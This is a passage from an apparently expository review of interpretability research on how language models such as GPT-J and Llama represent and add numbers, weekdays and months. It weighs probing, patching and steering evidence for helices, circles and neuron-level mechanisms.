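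The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the small equation. For *a* × 1.5, it recovers 66% of the effect, compared with 85% for PCA. The activations must therefore contain information about numbers that GPT-J uses for these tasks but the helix formula omits. Kantamneni and Tegmark do not identify this information.

### From two helices to a sum

In their account, GPT-J adds in four steps. The model first places *a* and *b* on helices at their own tokens. Attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, then copy both helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*. Finally, MLPs 19 to 27 and a few late heads use this helix to raise the score of the answer.

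Several interventions support this account. Of the 448 attention heads, 20 provide 84% of the effect of all the heads together, and 11 of these mainly carry the helices for *a* and *b*. At some layers, a helix for *a* + *b* with nine terms reproduces the last token's effect better than 27 principal components. GPT-J can answer 80% of the problems with about 1% of its neurons, whose inputs rise and fall with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* at the same periods as the helix. Replacing these inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly 75% of that performance.

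Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities in the third step, but they could not isolate that calculation. The Clock and the Pizza differ in this step, so the evidence that GPT-J uses the Clock is weaker than the evidence that it starts and ends with a helix. The helix for *a* + *b* also explains less in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and Llama may use other methods as well.

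The account helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gives a wrong number, it is off by exactly 10 more than 70% of the time. Its final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above or below the correct answer also score highly. Failing to carry a 1 doesn't explain these errors, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

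### Digits, waves and rules of thumb

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) describes each number as a set of circles, one for each decimal digit. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got a digit wrong. Levy and Geva fitted a circular probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000. On average across all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of new numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18° apart, so this probe could fail even if the model encodes the whole value.

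Digit circles are harder to tell apart from the helix than they seem. The circle for the last digit is the same as the helix's circle with period 10. On a circle for the tens digit, 10 to 19 share one point and 20 is 36° further on, whereas on the helix's circle with period 100 each number is 3.6° past the previous one. But a probe for the tens digit could succeed on either, because rotating the period-100 circle back by 16.2° and rounding each angle to the nearest multiple of 36° gives the correct tens digit for every number from 0 to 99. The positions of numbers that share a tens digit are better evidence of which circle a model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted GPT-J's circle without the numbers ending in 3, and 93 landed between 89 and 95. On a tens-digit circle, 93 would share a point with 95, so this result favours the period-100 circle, at least in GPT-J.

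Levy and Geva also moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. Llama 3 8B produced the intended number 10–15% of the time, and about half of its answers were at least close to it. A comparable edit along a line worked less than 1% of the time. The circles affect the output, but as Levy and Geva acknowledge, the model probably has other information about the number too.

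*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) used a probe built from sines and cosines of many frequencies. It recovered the exact value of numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly from the embeddings of most models tested. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended this to later layers and ordinary sentences, with over 90% accuracy in most cases. The models compared in that paper shared the same 63 strongest frequencies, so the helix's four periods are a simplification of the same kind of code. The exception is OLMo 2 32B, where the wave pattern barely appears. That model still gets only 0.05% of simple additions wrong, so a model can add well without the pattern.

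Peaks in a Fourier transform are weak evidence for any of these descriptions. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe recovered the last digit from the LSTM no better than chance. A peak means that the average positions for different last digits differ, but numbers with the same last digit can still vary so much that the groups overlap. Probes and patching are therefore better evidence than the peaks that first suggested the helix.

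*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives the account that seems to conflict most with the Clock. The researchers studied individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one algorithm. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those answers. Others respond when a number is even. In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of the arithmetic, and 91% of them fitted a simple rule of this kind. Disabling all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on problems that matched the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as a partial view of the mechanism.

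Many of these rules could be parts of a circle. A neuron that responds only to one stretch of the circle with period 10 fires for certain last digits, so it can be described both as a rule of thumb and as part of a periodic pattern. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model also uses them for questions about months and weekdays. When they disabled 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they disabled all the others in that MLP, it fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with its own period, and its neurons' combined outputs point to the sum's position on that circle. Disabling the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

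For addition in this layer, the neurons and the circles are the same mechanism at two levels of detail. The disagreement about other operations remains. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the helix fits worst on multiplication and division. A mixture of rules may describe those operations better.

### Beyond the helix

The helix formula implies that 7 is close to 8 in one part of the activation and to 17 in another, which a label such as "numbers in sums" would not convey, though it would be accurate. The formula also specifies what to patch in to make the model treat 30 as 7. It does not specify how the model combines two numbers, which took separate experiments on heads and neurons to investigate. The printed formula is also unusable without the fitted matrix *C*, which has 9 × 4,096 entries for each layer of GPT-J.

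The formula also covers a limited range. In GPT-J, the first principal component jumps at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different region. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only problems whose numbers are single tokens, but some models split every number into digits and have to assemble them first. The helix formula has no term for a carry. For ten-digit sums, *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account in which errors are usually off by one because noise pushes a carry signal across a digit boundary.

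## Whether "day of the week" describes the computation

Labeling a feature "day of the week" implies at least that the feature concerns weekdays. Readers may also infer that its values have the order of a week, with Sunday next to Monday. If the label is part of an explanation of how a model answers "What day is three days after Friday?", they may further infer that the model finds the answer by moving through that order. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

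The step from arrangement to use is tempting because the arithmetic fits so well:

1. In the model's activations, the weekdays lie on a circle in calendar order.
2. Counting forward *n* days is the same as turning *n* sevenths of the way around such a circle.
3. Therefore the model counts forward by turning around the circle.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. The first is about where activations lie and the second is about weeks, but neither covers what the model's layers do to an activation. A person who knows that the months form a cycle may still work out which month is six months after August by numbering August 8, adding 6 to get 14, and subtracting 12. The conclusion was still a reasonable guess, because small networks trained only on clock arithmetic calculate with circles, as in the Clock algorithm.

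### Moving the starting day

Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They paired every starting day with every interval from one to seven days, and every starting month with every interval from one to twelve months. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than the others. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. Both models had only trivial accuracy on the same kind of problem written as plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

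The researchers then intervened on the token that names the starting day. They reduced its activations to the top five principal components and fitted a probe that maps them onto an ideal circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's position on that circle, which they calculated from the formula rather than from a real Thursday prompt. They also replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, because the model might otherwise have recovered the original day from a copy elsewhere in the activation.

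In the early layers, this shifted the scores towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, but that comparison is not quite even. When the researchers replaced the five components, they left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any backup copies of the old day.

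The circle they had found earlier by clustering SAE directions also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, moving the day in that circle's plane left the new answer's score an average of 2.01 points above the old one's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. The SAE plane also transferred better to other layers. When they used the layer 8 planes at layer 6, the new answer scored 2.32 points higher than the old one with the SAE plane, but about the same with the fitted circle. In another test on Mistral 7B, they moved the activation to points all over the plane, out to twice the circle's radius, and concluded from the model's answers that the angle encodes the starting day.

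These experiments are good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but much weaker evidence that they add by rotating around it. Moving Thursday's position on the circle would change the answer in the same way if later layers converted that position into a number and then did ordinary addition.

Engels and colleagues studied the addition itself at the last token of the prompt. The models copy the starting day there at around layers 15 to 17, and MLPs then compute the answer. The answer did not form an obvious circle in the largest principal components, so they fitted a regression with a separate term for each starting day and each interval, and subtracted its predictions from the activations. At layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the residuals formed a very clear circle of answers. They suggested that the models may use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm. But the same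 circle would appear if a model computed the answer another way and only then represented it on a circle of weekdays.

The models' mistakes don't settle the question either. Of Mistral 7B's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 are exactly one day early. It also failed all seven questions about an interval of seven days, where a full turn would lead back to the starting day. Either a turn that stops slightly short or a sum that is too small by one could produce such errors. Llama 3 8B's 20 wrong answers are all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a fault in either kind of arithmetic.

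### Finding where the addition happens

Feucht and colleagues examined the addition step directly in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model plain sums such as "6+8=" and questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour clock times. For intervals of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

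They first searched for the parts of the activation that carry each piece of the problem. For example, if some set of directions holds the starting month, then copying that part of the activation from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October. A training procedure called distributed alignment search adjusts the directions so that such swaps give the predicted answer as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers ran it separately for the starting point, the interval and the answer in each task and layer, allowing at most 16 directions out of the 4,096 dimensions.

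Although they ran the searches separately, the researchers found the same location in every task, the MLP in layer 18 at the last token. Just before that MLP, swapping the starting point or the interval gave the predicted answer in 93–99% of held-out tests on months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but the researchers could now swap the answer itself, which worked in 85% of tests for months, 98% for weekdays, 94% for hours and 97% for plain addition. The layer 18 MLP therefore seems to produce the result from the two inputs.

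If the model found the result by rotating around the circle of months, that circle should be present at this point. Feucht and colleagues looked for it with the same kind of circular probe Engels and colleagues had used. At the token for the starting month or day, they found a circle for that month or day across many layers. But at the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had emerged.

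The missing circle is suggestive but not conclusive, because the probe could have missed a faint circle at layer 18. It used only the top five principal components, and the circle of answers in Mistral 7B became visible only after Engels and colleagues subtracted the contributions of the inputs.

### Exchanging sums and months

A stronger test is to swap the activations from a sum and a month question. If layer 18 adds ordinary numbers, "6+8=" and "six months after August" should produce the same result in the activation, so either activation should work in place of the other.

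Feucht and colleagues tried the exchange both ways, using the answer directions of both tasks. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February", which is month 14 if counting continues past December, and did not output the number 14. This worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly, and the success rate was at least 40% in all three cyclic tasks.

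In the other direction, they copied the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, and the model tended to output 14. Across all the month questions, more than 60% of these swaps produced the predicted sum, counting answers exactly 100 too high. None of the swaps raised the probability of a month name.

This second experiment is the best evidence against the idea that the model adds by moving around a circle of twelve months. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would occupy the same point on that circle. Yet the model output 3 after one swap and 15 after the other, so the activation at layer 18 still differs between sums that give the same month.

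We can also learn about the code from the answers that were 100 too high. A swap that raised the probability of 14 also raised that of 114, sometimes above that of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model can always answer calendar questions without a hundreds digit, because the sums are small. The pattern also fits the circles that models use for ordinary numbers, since numbers 100 apart have the same position on every circle.

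The evidence for weekdays is messier. Swapping weekday results into plain sums gave numbers that were consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. The same shift predicted the results of swaps in the opposite direction reasonably well. But in a separate steering experiment, the numbering that worked best had Saturday as 0. The two numberings could be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and the circles that matter most for weekdays have periods of 2, 5 and 10, on which 0 and 10 fall at the same point. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

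For the steering experiment, the researchers trained probes on plain sums to read the Fourier features. When they applied the probes to calendar questions at layer 18, they found the sums on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 or 12. They then used the probe directions to change the sum. For example, "four months after March" has the sum 7, so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked for months, weekdays and hours when averaged over many prompts.

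But they had to make each circle ten times its normal size. They take this to mean that the Fourier features at layer 18 may not fully override what later layers do. The results also varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets with "Seven months after January" but largely failed with "Three months after January". It is striking that probes trained on sums affect months at all, but the swaps are stronger evidence because they use values the model itself produced.

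### Twenty-eight shared neurons

The directions in all these swaps were learned through training, which can find directions that change the output even though the model does not normally rely on them. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, which uses the same method. Evidence from the model's neurons helps because nobody trained them to fit the hypothesis.

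The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues linked to plain addition are those in the layer 18 MLP that write most strongly into the answer directions for sums. The same selection method gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, all of which were among the 28 except one hour neuron. The table shows how disabling the 28 affects the calendar and clock tasks for intervals of up to one cycle. The unmodified model scored slightly lower in these runs than in the main results.

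| Task | Unmodified model | Only the 28 neurons active in this MLP | The 28 neurons disabled | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

With only these neurons active in the MLP, the model kept nearly all its accuracy on months and weekdays. Without them it lost about half its accuracy but stayed well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute. Reversing the sign of their outputs lowered accuracy more than disabling them did, to 15% on months, 20% on weekdays and 16% on hours.

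Individual neurons respond to months and hours as numbers. One neuron with a period of 10 responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June", because June is month 6. It responds the same way to "seventeen hours after 16:00", where both numbers are 10 higher.

Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of the activation. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the interval. In one of these, the first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and the second is high when the interval is one more than a multiple of 5, such as six or eleven hours. Feucht and colleagues think the multiplication helps the model combine the two inputs. The Clock's trigonometric identities also require such products, so the guess by Engels and colleagues may have been partly right,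 although the circles they proposed had the wrong periods.

### From August to February

For "six months after August", the activation at the word "August" holds the month's position on a circle of twelve. Attention copies the interval, six, to the last token at around layer 15, and the starting month follows by layer 18. By then, the directions for the starting point overlap between tasks far more than random directions would, so the model seems to now represent August as something like the number 8.

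The layer 18 neurons then add 8 and 6 on several circles at once. On an ideal circle with period 10, 8 is at 288° and 6 is at 216°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 4, the last digit of the sum. On the circle with period 20, the sum is at 252°, which is the position of 14. Together the circles identify the sum as 14. Later layers convert 14 into "February", and a circle of months reappears at the last token in layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how this conversion works.

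August therefore has at least two representations within one question, as a place in the year and as a number. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this is common in language models, which may have several partly overlapping representations of what people would treat as one concept. "Month of the year" is a good label for the circle at the word "August". For the activation that holds 14, it describes the topic of the question but not the quantity the model has computed.

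### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies examined different tokens and layers. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token in the early layers, whereas Feucht and colleagues studied the last token at layer 18. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) ran prompts like those of Engels and colleagues on three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the starting month at its own token had a strong effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the last token towards a different answer worked mainly in the final third. The switch between the two was sharp. An experiment on the input circle therefore ends at about the depth where the addition begins.

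Both papers report that the starting day or month lies on a circle at its own token. They conflict over the suggestion that models find the answer by turning around that circle. The evidence from months is strongly against this suggestion in Llama 3.1 8B. At least for this model, that evidence also counts against the broader claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Feucht and colleagues make no claim about other models, so Mistral 7B could still work differently. A different method is less likely in Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model they studied, but checking would require repeating the swaps between sums and months.

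As with calendar questions, a model can represent numbers on a curve but compare them using something simpler. Hindupur and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The number activations formed a curve, but changing them along a single direction was often enough to change the model's choice. One attention head carries information about the first number's size to the second number's token, where the sizes of the two numbers are represented along nearly perpendicular directions. Twelve neurons in the next two MLPs play a large part in the comparison.

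Hindupur and colleagues note that they showed these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are necessary to produce it, because the model may have other routes. Similarly, Engels and colleagues found that the circle carried the starting day when they averaged out the rest of the activation, but this does not show that the model depends on the circle when the rest is intact.

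*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also separates the geometry researchers observe from the meaning and computation they infer from it. It finds that the weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B behaves more like seven discrete states. Even describing the arrangement as a circle can therefore be too strong if "circle" implies that every point on it means something.

### What a better label would predict

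A description of how a model uses a representation should make predictions that a description of what the representation is about does not. For example, a model that adds months by turning around a circle should be equally accurate on "four months after January" and "four months after November", because both are the same movement from different starting points. Over intervals of up to two years, Llama 3.1 8B answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when it fell in a later year. The corresponding figures were 95% and 65% for days of the week, with weeks starting on Monday, and 100% and 61% for hours.

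Adding in ordinary numbers does not by itself explain these errors, because the model often gets the total right and the conversion wrong. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the result into a plain sum revealed the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of swaps. The conversion also gets worse as the total grows. Accuracy was 68% for totals from 13 to 24 and 31% for totals from 25 to 36.

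The wording of the question also matters. With the prompt from Feucht and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered about two-thirds of the questions that crossed into the next year, for intervals of up to twelve months. Haim and McNamee used the "calendar math" wording and compared only the model's scores for the twelve months, and the same model got 95% of all its month questions right. Even if all its mistakes were on questions that crossed into the next year, it still got about nine in ten of those right. Llama 3 8B made one mistake in 144 on similar prompts. Errors at the turn of the year are therefore a useful prediction for a particular prompt, but on their own they are weak evidence about the mechanism.

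The label "adds the month's number to the interval, then converts the total into a month, less reliably above 12" is longer than most, but it can be tested in more ways. Unlike "month of the year", it implies that totals of 3 and 15 remain distinct before the conversion, and that disabling the neurons that do the adding damages plain sums as well as calendar questions. An explainer shown only text about months would also have no basis for predicting that the neuron that responds to June responds to 06:00.

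## Whether positions between the days mean anything

The starting day has a position on a circle at its own token, regardless of what the model later does with it. The point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday might represent midnight or uncertainty about which of the two days it is, or it might have no meaning.

Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that every point on a fitted curve, including those between the days, stands for some value of the concept. Two kinds of evidence would support it: that some inputs naturally produce activations between the days, and that those activations affect the output as an intermediate value would.

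Whether intermediate values exist depends on which concept the model represents. "Day of the week" has seven values, so under Modell's definition its manifold is just seven points. "Time within the week" has a value for every moment, so its manifold would be the whole loop. Both concepts put Thursday next to Wednesday, so we cannot tell from the order of the days which one the model represents.

### Why the fitted ring is always smooth

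To draw the ring, Gupta and colleagues average the activations for each day over many prompts, which gives seven points. They then join the points with a periodic cubic spline, a closed chain of simple curves whose slopes and curvatures match where they meet. The spline passes through all seven averages and is smooth by construction. Averages for seven kinds of fruit would give an equally smooth loop, so a picture of the fitted ring is no evidence about whether positions between the days mean anything.

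The picture does contain evidence about the order of the days. There are 360 ways to join seven points into a closed loop, and Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest loop joins the days in calendar order for every ring they fitted.

### The case for a continuous ring

When Engels and colleagues first reported the weekday circle, they noted that the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours. To look for intermediate positions, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane where activations for the weekdays alone vary most. For each day, the "very early" phrase lay towards the previous day and the "very late" phrase towards the next, as they would if the circle represented time. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

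They only plotted the shifts and did not test whether these affect the output. In a separate experiment, they moved activations all over the plane but recorded only the highest-scoring day at each point. A map of those days has sharp borders whether the scores change gradually or suddenly, so this experiment does not show whether the shifts affect the output either.

In Mistral 7B, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January, so a position between two days or months can have a meaning. But these examples don't show that positions on the ring represent time, because a weekend is both days, not a moment between them.

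Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) make a more systematic case in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at layer 28 of 32, at the last token, just before the model answers. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same correct answer and fitted a spline, their activation manifold, through the averages.

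They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each question, the probabilities of the seven days, plus one figure for all other tokens, form a list of eight numbers, which is a point in an eight-dimensional space. Averaging these points by correct answer and fitting another spline gives the behaviour manifold. It is also a loop, because the model gives most of the leftover probability to neighbouring days. When the answer is Friday, for example, Thursday and Saturday come next. To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* are, Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common:

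*d*(*p*, *q*) = √(½ Σᵢ (√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)²)

They then compared distances in the two spaces for similar questions about weekdays, months, letters and people's ages. The table shows how strongly two measures of distance between activations correlate with distance along the behaviour curve.

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
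| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The spline curves clearly do better than straight lines, but this is little evidence about the positions between the days. If two curves run through the same days in the same order with fairly even steps, distances along them will agree whatever lies between the days. For weekdays, the researchers also added four points from each curve between every pair of days, so 84 of the 91 points they compared came from the curves and only seven were averages of real activations.

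The steering experiments are more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day. For weekdays, the curved paths scored 0.34 and the straight ones 0.93 on a measure of how far the outputs strayed from the behaviour curve. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the curved method kept part of each prompt's own activation, while the straight method replaced all of it.

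Seven separate states would also produce the orderly sequence, because the curved path from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight path misses them. The stretch between two neighbouring days is the real test, and there the probability moved gradually from one day to the other. A point halfway between them could then mean that the model is uncertain between the two answers.

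Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a chosen path along the behaviour curve. For weekdays, these activations followed the activation curve with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This is good evidence that, just before the answer, gradual changes around the loop go with gradual changes in the output. It does not show that the model uses the positions between days when nobody is steering it. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by the company behind the research, describes both the activations and the outputs as seven clusters in a circle.

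### Steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues steered much earlier, at layer 2, at the token that names the day, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." At the end of these sentences, the names of the days get only 2% of the next-token probability. In questions about weekdays they get 74%, which might force the output into seven categories.

The researchers moved the activation around the ring at constant speed in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect at the final full stop. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Activations at later layers followed the same pattern, and the contrast between slow and fast change grew with depth. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

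The difference in depth matters because few layers remain after layer 28, so changing the activation there changes the scores almost directly. The scores would probably shift smoothly between any two answers, related or not. After layer 2, the model has many more layers that can amplify some differences and suppress others.

The two results differ in token as well as depth. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, they found the staircase at the token for the starting day and the smooth response at the token before the answer, which the model computes by base-10 addition. Steering the starting day succeeded about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but the rate had fallen to zero by layer 22. Steering the answer failed completely until layer 18 and reached 83% at layer 31. Steering hardly ever works on both rings at the same depth, so these experiments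 cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the token. The staircase and the smooth response also conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns the day in the question and the second concerns the day in the answer.

Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity directly by calculating how much a tiny change to the layer 2 activation, at each point on and around the ring, would alter the activation at a late layer. Earlier work had found that activations from real text tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, with more sensitive regions between them. The map for the weekdays had seven low-sensitivity regions, one at each day. These regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

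The next table shows, for each direction of the tiny change, how many times more sensitive the late activation was at positions between the days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
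| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row shows the staircase again, which is steep in two of the three models. The other rows are closer to a test for plateaus, and they show modest effects in Llama and Mistral and none in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues say that nobody knows what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations a model normally produces.

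They also considered whether the seven steps simply reflect the seven weekday names among the possible outputs. The names account for much of the size of the effect on the output, but not for its pattern. Even in sentences where the names are very unlikely, their scores change a great deal as the activation moves around the ring. Removing them from the output made the effect much smaller, but seven peaks remained, and the tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays.

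A staircase could also arise from a continuous code if later layers round each position to the nearest day, just as a digital clock without a seconds display shows the same time for a whole minute. The steps show how the rest of the model responds to intermediate positions, but finding out whether activations normally occupy those positions requires a different test.

### Looking for something in the gaps

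Positions between the days could most obviously represent time of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 different hours for each day. The hours shifted the activations around the ring in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring represented time through the week, each hour would span about 2.1°, and noon to midnight about 26°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

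The model represents the hour almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The main direction for clock time is at 88° to that plane, which contains only 0.2% of the variation between the hours. To test which part the model uses, Gupta and colleagues took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and read the hour the model predicted. If the weekday ring represented continuous time, moving halfway from Wednesday towards Thursday should bring the prediction close to midnight, but it changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the direction from "early" to "late", which lies off the ring, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the reverse moved it 1.8 hours earlier.

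This is the strongest evidence against reading the ring as continuous time, because it tests the proposed meaning directly and includes a comparison that works. But it comes from Llama, and the original shifts came from Mistral 7B, where the same intervention might give a different result.

The second possibility is that the gaps between days encode uncertainty about which day is meant. If so, activations should move around the ring as certainty shifts from one day to another. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", which ranged from certainty about one day, through an even split, to certainty about the other. The activations mostly moved inwards along the first day's spoke and then outwards along the second's. At an even split they were 21–27% closer to the centre than at full certainty, but no further from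 the nearest spoke. This fits the idealised circle, where distance from the centre indicates how strongly a day is present.

Averaging the activations would have hidden this result, because if half lie near Monday and half near Thursday, their mean falls between the two, where there may be no activations. Gupta and colleagues looked at the two clusters separately. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern, although the clusters for adjacent days were too close together to separate cleanly. Gupta and colleagues also had to read the activation at the end of the sentence, after both days had appeared. This is not the best place to look for fine structure, because in ordinary text the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size after the weekday token.

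Finally, they searched for anything else that might fill the gaps, using 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. Before any correction, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the gaps looked full. The surrounding text might have been moving all seven days together, so the researchers swapped the final word of each excerpt for each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This removes any shift that all the days share, but not a rotation around the ring, which moves Monday and Thursday in different directions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven clear clusters.

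Context therefore mostly shifts the whole arrangement and barely rotates it. Each excerpt had only 16 tokens, so longer passages might still rotate it. The search also covered only excerpts ending in one of the seven day names, so it could not have found the "weekend" that Engels and colleagues saw between Saturday and Sunday.

### Concepts that do have values in between

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays may be an especially unfavourable case for continuity, because there are only seven and the model reads each one as a separate word. Temperature varies continuously, so points between a model's average activations for different temperatures could represent real temperatures. When Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B between these averages, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. They report similar results for age and colour.

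According to *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), hue forms a closed curve in models that process both images and text, but the hues that people call green are bunched together on it. Every point on a loop can therefore be meaningful even when equal steps along it don't represent equal changes in the concept.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested a continuous quantity, a car's position, in a small network that predicts the next image in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which the car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. When they moved the activation along the fitted curve, the car in the predicted images climbed smoothly. When they moved it along a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation and behaviour curves, but they calculated the "behaviour"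 from how close each activation lay to the average activation for each position. Because both curves come from the same activations, the images are better evidence than the correlation.

The closest equivalent in a language model is in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026). Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number came to resemble the bell curve. They call the model's implicit estimate of the mean and standard deviation its "belief". When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the model's activations formed a smooth curve.

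The mean of a list of numbers can take any value in this range, so there is a correct answer for what lies between two points. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise each mean, and found that they could construct the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without training it. This check is impossible for weekdays because there is no day between Wednesday and Thursday.

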